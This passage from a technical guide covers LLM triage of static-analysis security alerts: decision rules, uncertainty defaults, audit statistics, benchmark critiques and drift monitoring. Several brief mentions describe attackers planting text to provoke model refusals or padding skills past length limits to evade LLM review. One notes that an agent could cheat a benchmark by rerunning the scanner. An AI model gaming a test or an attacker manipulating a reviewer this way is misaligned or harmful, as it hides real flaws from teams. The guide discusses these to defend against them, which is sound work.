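A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for these measurements. GitLab's *Detect false positives automatically* describes a feature that labels an alert "likely false positive" if the model's confidence is 80% or more. If an 80% score were accurate, one in five alerts with that score would be real, and closing them unchecked would save money only if a missed flaw cost less than $75. GitLab leaves the dismissal to a person, who must explain it in a comment.

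### Facts and approximations

Some alerts report something the detector has established. If a file's hash matches known malware, the file is, for practical purposes, identical to a catalogued sample. If a service accepts a leaked key, the key works. An LLM can't refute either finding by reading the file, so it should not be able to close these alerts.

A rule can check a fact correctly and still flag something that isn't a problem. A malware catalogue can list a harmless file by mistake, and security projects keep malware samples on purpose. A working key may be one that its owner meant to publish. In these cases, a person has reason to grant an exception for that exact file or key. Such exceptions should be rare enough that checking them takes little time.

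The facts behind a decision can also change. Semgrep automatically changes the status of a leaked-credential alert when a rescan finds that the credential is no longer valid. It is then reasonable to stop blocking the code change, but the team still has to investigate whether anyone used the credential while it worked.

A data-flow alert is an approximation, and the LLM's judgment may be more accurate, as it was for the map that held a harmless constant under one key. The rule should let the LLM dismiss an alert if it cites specific code and has a good measured record on that type of flaw. Where a wrong dismissal would do serious harm, a person or a proof should confirm the LLM's decision. But in the worked example, people would have to read 499 dismissed alerts to recover 24 flaws, at a cost of about $310 per flaw. That is a small expense for a kernel or a payment system, but it may be too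 much for an internal reporting tool.

Deterministic tools also rely on approximations when they dismiss alerts. Aikido's *SAST AutoTriage* describes a reachability engine that marks alerts as ignored before they reach an LLM, for example when it finds no path from untrusted input to a dangerous call. An engine that can't trace a certain kind of call will dismiss the alert for the same real flaw on every scan. These dismissals need the same records and spot checks as the LLM's.

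A lack of alerts from the detector shouldn't override the LLM's judgment, because the detector's rules may not cover the flaw. An input that triggers the flaw should override a verdict from either tool. Whoever owns the policy should decide policy questions, such as whether a weak hash is acceptable in a cache.

### A decision table

The table below applies this with four actions. "Block" stops the change until someone resolves the alert. "Warn" shows the alert to the developer, who can carry on. "Queue" sends the alert to a person who has to decide. "Close" removes it from view but keeps a record.

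| Detector's report | LLM flags it | LLM passes it | No usable LLM verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with known malware | Block | Block until a person clears it | Block |
| Credential that still works | Block | Block until a person clears it | Block |
| Approximation, costly if real | Block | Queue, or close if there is a proof | Queue |
| Approximation, minor if real | Warn | Close | Warn |
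| Breach of a written policy | Block or warn, as the policy requires | Queue for the policy's owner | Warn |
| Nothing | Block if a trigger works, otherwise queue | Let through | Retry, then queue |

"Costly" means the likely loss exceeds the break-even value for that type of alert. A team with good measurements can move a type of flaw to a different row. For example, it can close the command injection alerts its reviewer dismisses if that reviewer rarely dismisses real ones.

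The most debatable entry is the one that blocks whenever both checkers flag a possible data flow. In the worked example, a quarter of those blocks would be wrong if the checkers' errors were independent, and more than two-thirds would be wrong if they shared false alarms. A team that sees rates close to the higher figure should warn instead, or block only after someone has confirmed the alert.

Semgrep's product is stricter than this table in one place. According to Semgrep's *Triage and remediate findings*, an alert that the LLM classifies as a false positive becomes "provisionally ignored" but still blocks a merge if its rule belongs to a blocking policy. The product also never sets aside a finding from its AI-powered detection, even if the AI triage later classifies it as a false positive, so a person has to close it.

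### Two defaults for uncertainty

EVIDENT, the system for kernel warnings, keeps every alert that its analyser can't clear, including those marked "unresolved", for which it got no usable result.

Li and colleagues checked 200 warnings with each of four LLMs and got 85 unresolved results, six of which were real bugs. At $15 a review, reading all 85 costs about $210 per bug, a low price for kernel code. An undecided result was a much stronger sign of a bug when an LLM made the decision itself. Codex and BugLens left seven warnings undecided across all their configurations, and all seven were real bugs. The sample is tiny, but a pipeline that recorded "uncertain" as "clean" would have missed all seven.

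*sast-triage* (2026), an open-source tool that runs after a scanner in a team's build system, has a different default. An LLM agent reads the code behind each alert and answers "benign", "exploitable" or "uncertain". The tool blocks the change only if the agent answers "exploitable" and cites lines of code. According to the documentation, developers soon switch off a check that blocks changes over noise. Teams can also choose to block on "uncertain".

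The two defaults conflict less than they seem to. Neither system closes an alert because of an uncertain answer. EVIDENT's default determines whether an alert can leave the queue, while sast-triage's also determines whether a developer can merge the code. An uncertain alert in sast-triage stays in the report but doesn't block the merge, so if nobody reads the report, the effect is the same as dismissing the alert.

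Alerts in long, complicated code are also more likely to end up uncertain, because the agent stops after 10 rounds or 60,000 tokens by default. The models at Tencent also made the most mistakes in this kind of code. The tool reviews at most 50 alerts per run unless the team raises the limit, and alerts beyond the limit never block. A very large change can therefore get less scrutiny per alert than a small one.

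When code comes from colleagues, it is reasonable to let it through with an uncertain alert if someone has to read the alert by a set date. Packages or skills from strangers should be blocked when the result is uncertain, because an attacker can deliberately cause uncertainty by including text that makes the model refuse. The rule also needs a default for when the model answers late. According to Semgrep's *Why are some of my findings in Open status*, an alert stays open if the LLM's answer doesn't arrive in time, and a later "false positive" verdict adds a label without closing the alert.

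sast-triage protects its "benign" verdicts in several ways. The model has to cite lines, the tool checks the citations, and a person has to merge the file that stores the verdicts. On the 2,376 alerts from the OWASP Benchmark, it still wrongly called 42 real flaws benign: 25 trust boundary violations, 12 cases of weak hashing, four command injections and one insecure cookie. The documentation doesn't give the number of real flaws among the alerts, so this isn't an error rate. It also states that the agent wrongly dismissed no injection or cryptography flaws, which contradicts its own counts.

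A team can choose types of flaw that the tool isn't allowed to dismiss, so any "benign" verdict on them becomes "uncertain". Applying this rule to the four types listed would have kept all 42 flaws visible, but the list comes from the same test, so it may not cover the types wrongly dismissed in another codebase.

A tool can confirm that the cited line exists, but that doesn't show the line makes the code safe. In the Android audio driver, the bounds check existed, but negative numbers still got past it. Human approval is also weakest at the start, when a single merge can contain verdicts on the whole backlog.

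### What to record and when to reopen

For each decision, the pipeline should store:

- the detector's version, the rule and its raw output
- the model's version, the prompt and a hash of every file the model received
- both original verdicts, including refusals and timeouts
- the evidence, such as cited lines, a harness or a trigger
- who or what made the final decision, when and why

EVIDENT keeps the harness, the result of each check and the analyser's output, so anyone can rerun the analysis without trusting the LLM's explanation. The audit trail in Checkmarx's *Version 3.61* (2026) records the values before and after each change, who made it and whether it was a bulk action. Recording bulk actions is useful because a person who closes 200 alerts with one click hasn't judged each one.

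The reason for closing an alert needs its own field. Semgrep offers "false positive", "acceptable risk" and "no time to fix", and only the first means the alert was wrong. A team that counts all three as false alarms may teach its LLM to dismiss real flaws.

A closed alert should reopen when the reason for closing it no longer holds. sast-triage handles part of this by storing a hash of the cited code, so the verdict expires when any cited line changes. It also recommends a regular scan of the whole repository, because a change in one file can make the code behind an old alert in another file exploitable.

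That scan can miss problems because it reuses stored verdicts if the flagged and cited lines are the same. Suppose the LLM dismissed an alert because no caller passes user input to a function. If a developer adds such a caller in a new file, none of the stored lines change, so the scan reuses the dismissal. Dismissals that depend on something being absent should expire after a fixed time, or the pipeline should repeat the search that supported them.

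How a scanner identifies an alert also affects which dismissed alerts reopen. Semgrep identifies an alert by its rule, file path, matching lines and a counter for duplicates. Moving a file therefore creates a new alert, which causes an unnecessary review but is safe. Changing a sanitizer in another file doesn't change the alert's identity, so an old dismissal can stay in force. Semgrep also applies a person's triage decision to the same alert on other branches, where the safeguard that justified the decision may not exist.

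When the team discovers a mistake, it should also reopen related alerts. If someone finds that a helper function doesn't make data safe, the team can search the stored evidence for every dismissal that cites that function.

### Turning verdicts into rules

Once people have settled a disagreement, the team can often add the answer to the detector so that nobody has to settle it again. If the LLM found a real flaw that no rule covers, the fix shows what the flawed code looked like. Autogrep, described in Security Boulevard (2025), uses an LLM to turn such fixes into Semgrep rules and then filters the rules.

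A new rule should match the vulnerable code but not the fixed version. The team should run it on the whole codebase before letting it block anything, because a rule based on one example may match only that example or flag hundreds of harmless calls. For the redirect flaw, a useful rule would match any decoding step between the address check and the redirect, whatever the variables are called.

Confirmed false alarms can also lead to new rules, such as one that lists a company's own function as a sanitizer. Such an exception hides alerts if it is wrong, so before adopting it, the team should rerun the detector with the new rule on every flaw it has confirmed and check that none disappears. The team should also limit the exception to the type of flaw that the function prevents, since a function that makes text safe for a web page may not make it safe for a database query.

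Lessons that don't fit a detector rule can be given to the reviewing model instead. Red Hat (2026) had LLMs extract recurring patterns from about 8,000 alerts that its analysts had labelled, across more than 200 software packages. Its system gives the reviewing model only the patterns relevant to each alert. No package appeared in both the training and test data, so the model couldn't score well by recognising a package. Red Hat reports an average improvement of about 10% in common metrics, with smaller gains for stronger models. It doesn't report how many real flaws the system dismissed. An analyst's mistake could also become a pattern that affects many later verdicts.

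Basing rules on the LLM's findings also makes the two checkers more alike. The detector catches more, but some of its alerts now rely on the LLM's criteria for a flaw. The team should measure the overlap in the checkers' errors again before treating their agreement as strong evidence.

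## Testing whether the language model improves the pipeline

The rules for settling disagreements depend on error rates that each team has to measure on its own code. The most direct test is to run the detector alone, the LLM alone and the two together on the same code, and have people judge what each finds.

### Three runs on the same code

The test needs some undisputed flaws. A good source is the team's repositories as they stood just before recent security fixes, preferably fixes made after the model's training cutoff. Before the first run, the team should freeze the detector's version and rules, the model's version and the prompt.

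When the LLM works alone, it shouldn't see the detector's report, run the detector itself or look up the fixes online. Xiong and Zhang switched off web browsing to prevent such lookups. On 50 of their false alarms, the agent correctly dismissed 43 without browsing and 41 with it, so the restriction seems to have done no harm. Each set-up with an LLM also needs several runs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, the LLM found three of four known flaws in WordPress plugins, but its detection rate was at most 63%, so a single run could easily have missed any of them.

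All three set-ups should get the same budget of money and reviewers' time, because the result can depend on the budget. Suppose a detector raises 600 alerts, 60 of them real, and each review takes ten minutes. In 40 hours, reviewers can read 240 alerts picked at random and will find about 24 real flaws. An LLM filter that dismisses 95% of the false alarms and 20% of the real flaws leaves 75 alerts, 48 of them real. Reviewers can read those in 12.5 hours. If they spend the remaining time on the dismissed alerts, they will find about four more real flaws.

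For this team, the filter doubles the number of flaws found. But a team with 100 hours could read all 600 alerts and find all 60 flaws. If it instead closes the alerts that the filter dismissed, it saves 87.5 hours but misses 12 flaws. At $90 an hour, that saves about $660 for each missed flaw.

The team should also tune the detector as carefully as the prompt. Semgrep found none of the four known flaws in the WordPress plugins, but the researchers used its free edition with standard rule sets and acknowledge that better rules might have found more. It is also useful to compare the LLM with a second detector, since adding any checker tends to find more flaws, and the LLM isn't worth its fees if a free scanner would have found the same extra ones. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), the successor to Snyk's earlier benchmark, cites research on 192 real vulnerabilities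 in C projects. Single analysers missed 47% to 80% of them, while combinations missed 30% to 69% but flagged 15 percentage points more functions.

Reviewers then judge the findings without knowing which tool produced them. Someone outside the review rewrites every finding in the same short form (file, line, type of flaw and claimed path), merges duplicates and shuffles the list. That person also has to remove the LLM's explanations, because their style reveals the source and their arguments may sway the reviewers. Two reviewers should judge each finding independently.

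Labelling warnings by hand is slow. Li, Jiang and colleagues took more than 150 person-hours to label 355 warnings and work out why the false ones were false, or about 25 minutes per warning. Two people labelled each of the 364 warnings in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025), which took about 100 person-hours in total.

The results should list the real flaws gained and lost compared with the detector alone, along with the review hours and money spent. A net gain of five could mean five gained and none lost, or eight gained and three lost. The second result is weaker evidence of improvement. If the two set-ups were equally good, 11 differences would split at least as unevenly as eight to three about 23% of the time.

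Leaving out one of the three runs makes it hard to tell where a gain comes from. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) compared its own combined scanner for agent skills with an LLM alone on the same 1,325 cases. The LLM missed only 11 of 668 harmful cases but wrongly flagged 362 of 657 harmless ones. The combined scanner missed 3 and wrongly flagged 9. Reporting only recall would have hidden that the LLM alone flagged more than half of the harmless skills, which makes it of little use as a scanner.

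### Auditing closed alerts

Wrongful dismissals are hard to notice once a pipeline is running. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so a wrongly dismissed attack can continue undetected. The team therefore has to check a random sample of closed alerts for mistakes.

The team lists every alert the LLM closed in some period, such as a quarter, and selects a random sample to check. If reviewers chose the alerts themselves, they would favour ones that look interesting or quick. The team mixes the sample with some alerts that the LLM upheld and hides the verdicts, so that reviewers can't assume every alert is harmless.

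If a share p of all the closed alerts is real, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no real flaw is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n
```

For 300 alerts, the limit is about 1%. The next table shows how the limit rises if the sample contains real flaws. The last column is the break-even loss at the upper limit if a review costs $15.

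| Real flaws among 300 | Best estimate of p | 95% upper limit | Break-even loss at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | $1,500 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | $950 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | $580 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | $430 |

Checking 300 alerts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours and costs $4,500. Careful labelling can take 25 minutes per alert, which raises the cost to about $11,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 alerts, which few teams can afford.

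An audit sample with no real flaws in it is less reassuring when the LLM closes many alerts. If 1% of 10,000 closed alerts were real flaws, the LLM would have dismissed 100 of them. If reviewers confirmed another 100 among the alerts left open, the LLM would have dismissed half the real flaws the detector found, and the audit sample could still have contained none.

The limit also applies only to the mix of alerts in the sample. If 15 of the 300 alerts concern weak hashing and none is real, the limit for weak hashing alone is 18%. It is better to sample each type of flaw the team worries about separately, and to weight each result by the number of closed alerts of that type when combining them.

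Reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of real flaws, a limit of 1% becomes 1.25%. The team can estimate how many flaws reviewers recognise by adding some known ones to the sample without telling them. The result describes alerts already closed, so it is no longer a guide to future dismissals once the model, the prompt or the kind of code changes.

The same arithmetic applies to published tests in which the researchers knew which alerts were real. EVIDENT lost none of 40 real bugs, which is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%. The agent in Xiong and Zhang's 50-alert C and C++ test lost one of 28, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 16%, or 18% with the more cautious two-sided interval that many statistics packages report. To show that a reviewer loses fewer than 1% of real flaws, a team would need to test it on about 300 known real flaws without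 it losing any.

### How a test can mislead

A model may have seen a public benchmark, or the fixes for the flaws in it, during training. Xiong and Zhang tested whether models could guess the OWASP labels from file names. They also searched 15,636 agent logs for phrases such as "memorized" and found none that referred to the benchmark. The search is weak evidence against memorization, because memorized material can affect a model's answers without being mentioned in its logs. Flaws disclosed after the model's training are safer test cases, and so is a private collection of the team's own settled alerts.

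Synthetic code is useful for developing a reviewer because the correct answers are known. *Using LLMs to filter out false positives from static code analysis*, by Maring and Qian, describes how the monitoring company Datadog built an LLM filter for its scanner. Datadog's engineers tuned the prompt, model and sampling settings on the synthetic OWASP Benchmark, partly to avoid the ambiguity of real code. But the filter has to handle that ambiguity in every customer's repository. Maring and Qian report "strong" detection rates without giving numbers.

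They also found that prompts that caught more real flaws let more false alarms through. The best balance depends on how common real flaws are, so a prompt tuned on a benchmark where half the items are flawed may be a poor choice for a queue where 5% are.

An unrealistic mix of alerts also distorts overall accuracy. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on alerts about network attacks. On one set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 was 97.1% accurate but missed one of the five real attacks. Dismissing all 35 alerts would have been 86% accurate. Because the set had only five attacks, the model's true miss rate could be above 60%.

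Missing answers can also make a reviewer look better than it is. *Scan Before You Install* left 34 skills out of one LLM review because their instructions were longer than 120,000 characters, and an attacker could pad a skill to that length. In CatchBench, a parsing error discarded five usable replies. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* cites the SecPRBench benchmark, in which recall was 8.3 points lower with OpenAI's Codex Security than with the same model alone, mostly because Codex Security abstained. The team should therefore test the whole product it plans to use, count every abstention, and report how many were on real flaws.

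Finally, the model or prompt may change after the test. Anthropic's *How Semgrep delivers AI-powered code security with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* reports that Semgrep's assistant identified false positives with 16% higher accuracy when running on Claude than on GPT-4o. This is a marketing case study, but it suggests that replacing the model can change the results substantially, and the next replacement could make them worse. Prompts matter at least as much. In *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (2026), two variations on a prompt cut the models' scores for detecting vulnerabilities to nearly zero in most cases.

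A team can guard against changes in the model by pinning its version and, before switching to a new one, running both versions on the same alerts. People then need to read only the alerts on which the two versions disagree.

### SastBench and its labels

Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a benchmark score until the labelling process is public and someone has tested it for shortcuts. SastBench, a triage benchmark by Feiglin and Dar, is a good example because they published their labelling process and a test for shortcuts.

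They located the catalogued vulnerabilities from the commits that fixed them. They then removed Semgrep findings that were of the same type as the known vulnerability or in the same function, and assumed the rest were false positives.

One of the real entries is a redirect flaw, CVE-2025-54793, in which the program's check let through addresses beginning with two slashes. With a basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed the flaw because it assumed that a variable called `pathname` could hold only a path on the same site. With a detailed security prompt, it worked through the check and confirmed the flaw.

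Feiglin and Dar rank the agents by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives guessing a score of zero. The table shows some of the agents, and its last row shows a small neural network that Feiglin and Dar trained to look for shortcuts.

| Reviewer | Supposed false alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 65% | 42% | 0.148 |
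| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed prompt | 45% | 28% | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 56% | 41% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands | 28% | 21% | 0.047 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic prompt | 53% | 52% | 0.007 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, basic prompt | 73% | 77% | −0.020 |
| Small neural network | 88% | 61% | 0.26 |

The network received only a numerical summary of each entry, while the agents could explore the repository. Feiglin and Dar tested the network on 603 entries from repositories it hadn't trained on. They call its success limited and conclude that shortcuts are unlikely to explain a strong result, but it outscored every agent. The comparison is uneven because the network had learned from labelled examples and the agents had not. Still, the result suggests that catalogued vulnerabilities and Semgrep findings differ in ways that may have nothing to do with whether a flaw is real.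 Feiglin and Dar also point out that an agent could cheat by rerunning Semgrep and checking whether its findings match the locations.

SastBench takes its real flaws from the vulnerability catalogue, whether or not Semgrep would have flagged them. Agents may therefore dismiss these flaws at a different rate than real flaws that a scanner reports.

Feiglin and Dar say that their F2 column gives extra weight to recall, but its values match the formula for F0.5, which favours precision. Recalculating the scores as F2 puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the detailed prompt first at 0.39, just ahead of Gemini, but upholding every entry without reading it would score 0.38.

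For these reasons, SastBench is a poor source of error rates for a particular pipeline. It is more useful for comparing prompts or models on the same entries, but Feiglin and Dar ran each configuration only once, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.

### Semgrep's 96% agreement

Semgrep sells an LLM assistant that triages its scanner's alerts. Li and Jayaram (2025), in *Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers*, report that customers who audit the assistant's decisions agree with it more than 96% of the time. According to Semgrep's methods page, users see the assistant's suggestion on a code change and can click thumbs up or down. The dataset covers more than 6.5 million findings, but the company doesn't give the number of votes.

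The figure therefore measures how often people who chose to respond approved a verdict they had already seen. Customers decide which findings to rate or audit, and those may be the easy ones. Semgrep raised a similar concern about an earlier feedback system that made users type commands, saying in *How we built an AppSec AI that security researchers agree with* (2025) that disappointed users might have moved on without responding. Buttons make voting easier, but users can still choose not to vote.

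The bigger problem is that the user sees the assistant's verdict first, along with reasons that may persuade them. If 97% of dismissals are right, a user who approves all of them without reading the code produces 100% agreement, and the 3% that are wrong go undetected.

Semgrep's researchers labelled more than 2,000 findings and compared the assistant's verdicts with their labels. The two agreed on about 55% of the findings, at a time when user feedback showed agreement of over 90%. Most of the disagreements were harmless to security, because the assistant had upheld alerts that the researchers considered false. It matched their labels on 91% of the real flaws but only 25% of the false alarms.

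After changes to the model and prompt, these figures rose to 96% and 41%. This 96% is the share of real flaws that the assistant upheld, so it differs from the customers' 96%. In *Announcing an AI AppSec engineer that users agree with*, published the same day, Li (2025) says only that researchers agree with the assistant 96% of the time. The first set of percentages implies that about 45% of the findings were real. With that mix, the later version would agree with the researchers on about 66% of all findings, and about 7% of its dismissals would be real flaws.

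The customers' figure has also hardly changed. It was 96% at the assistant's general release, 95% in January 2025 and 96% that August, even though Semgrep changed the model and the share of findings filtered out rose from about 20% to about 60%. Li and Jayaram say the company holds accuracy steady and lets a better model dismiss more alerts. That may be true, but the figure was above 90% even when researchers agreed with only 55% of the verdicts, so a decline would be slow to show up in it.

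Even if its error rate stays the same, the assistant will miss more flaws as it dismisses more findings. If 4% of dismissals were wrong, the assistant would have wrongly dismissed 80 of every 10,000 findings when it filtered out 20%, and would wrongly dismiss 240 at 60%. Semgrep's newer internal reviews don't establish the error rate, because its engineers see the assistant's recommendations when they judge the findings. A random sample of dismissals, judged by people who can't see the assistant's verdicts, would be much better evidence.

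### Signs of trouble in operation

Between audits, a team can watch for changes that are easy to measure, such as a rise in the share of alerts the LLM dismisses. If the LLM normally dismisses 60% of about 200 alerts a week, chance typically moves the weekly figure by 3 or 4 points, so a jump to 70% needs an explanation. The cause may be harmless, such as a noisy new rule in the detector, or it may be a model update or a fault that records failed reviews as dismissals. The team can usually narrow down the cause by splitting the rate by type of flaw, and can check a sample of the newly dismissed alerts to see whether they were false.

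Verdicts that flip between runs are another warning. The team can keep about 100 settled alerts, half of them real flaws, and rerun the model on them every week with the same input. The team should count flips on the real flaws separately, because obvious false alarms seldom flip and would hide a change in the overall flip rate. An alert whose verdict flips should go to a person, even if the latest verdict is a dismissal.

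Refusals and failed readings matter most when they cluster. Even a refusal rate of 0.5% across a company could include every file in one package. Grouping the failures by file size, repository and contributor helps to separate their causes. Failures on the largest files suggest that the input is too long, as it was for one of the models Iranmanesh and colleagues tested. Failures on files from a single outside contributor may mean that somebody has planted text to provoke them.

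The most serious sign is an incident that traces back to a closed alert. After every breach, penetration test or outside vulnerability report, someone should search the closed alerts for the same file, function and type of flaw. If one matches, the team should stop automatic closing for that type of flaw and recheck every dismissal that relied on the same reasoning. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the LLM has dismissed few flaws, because attackers and testers discover only some of them.
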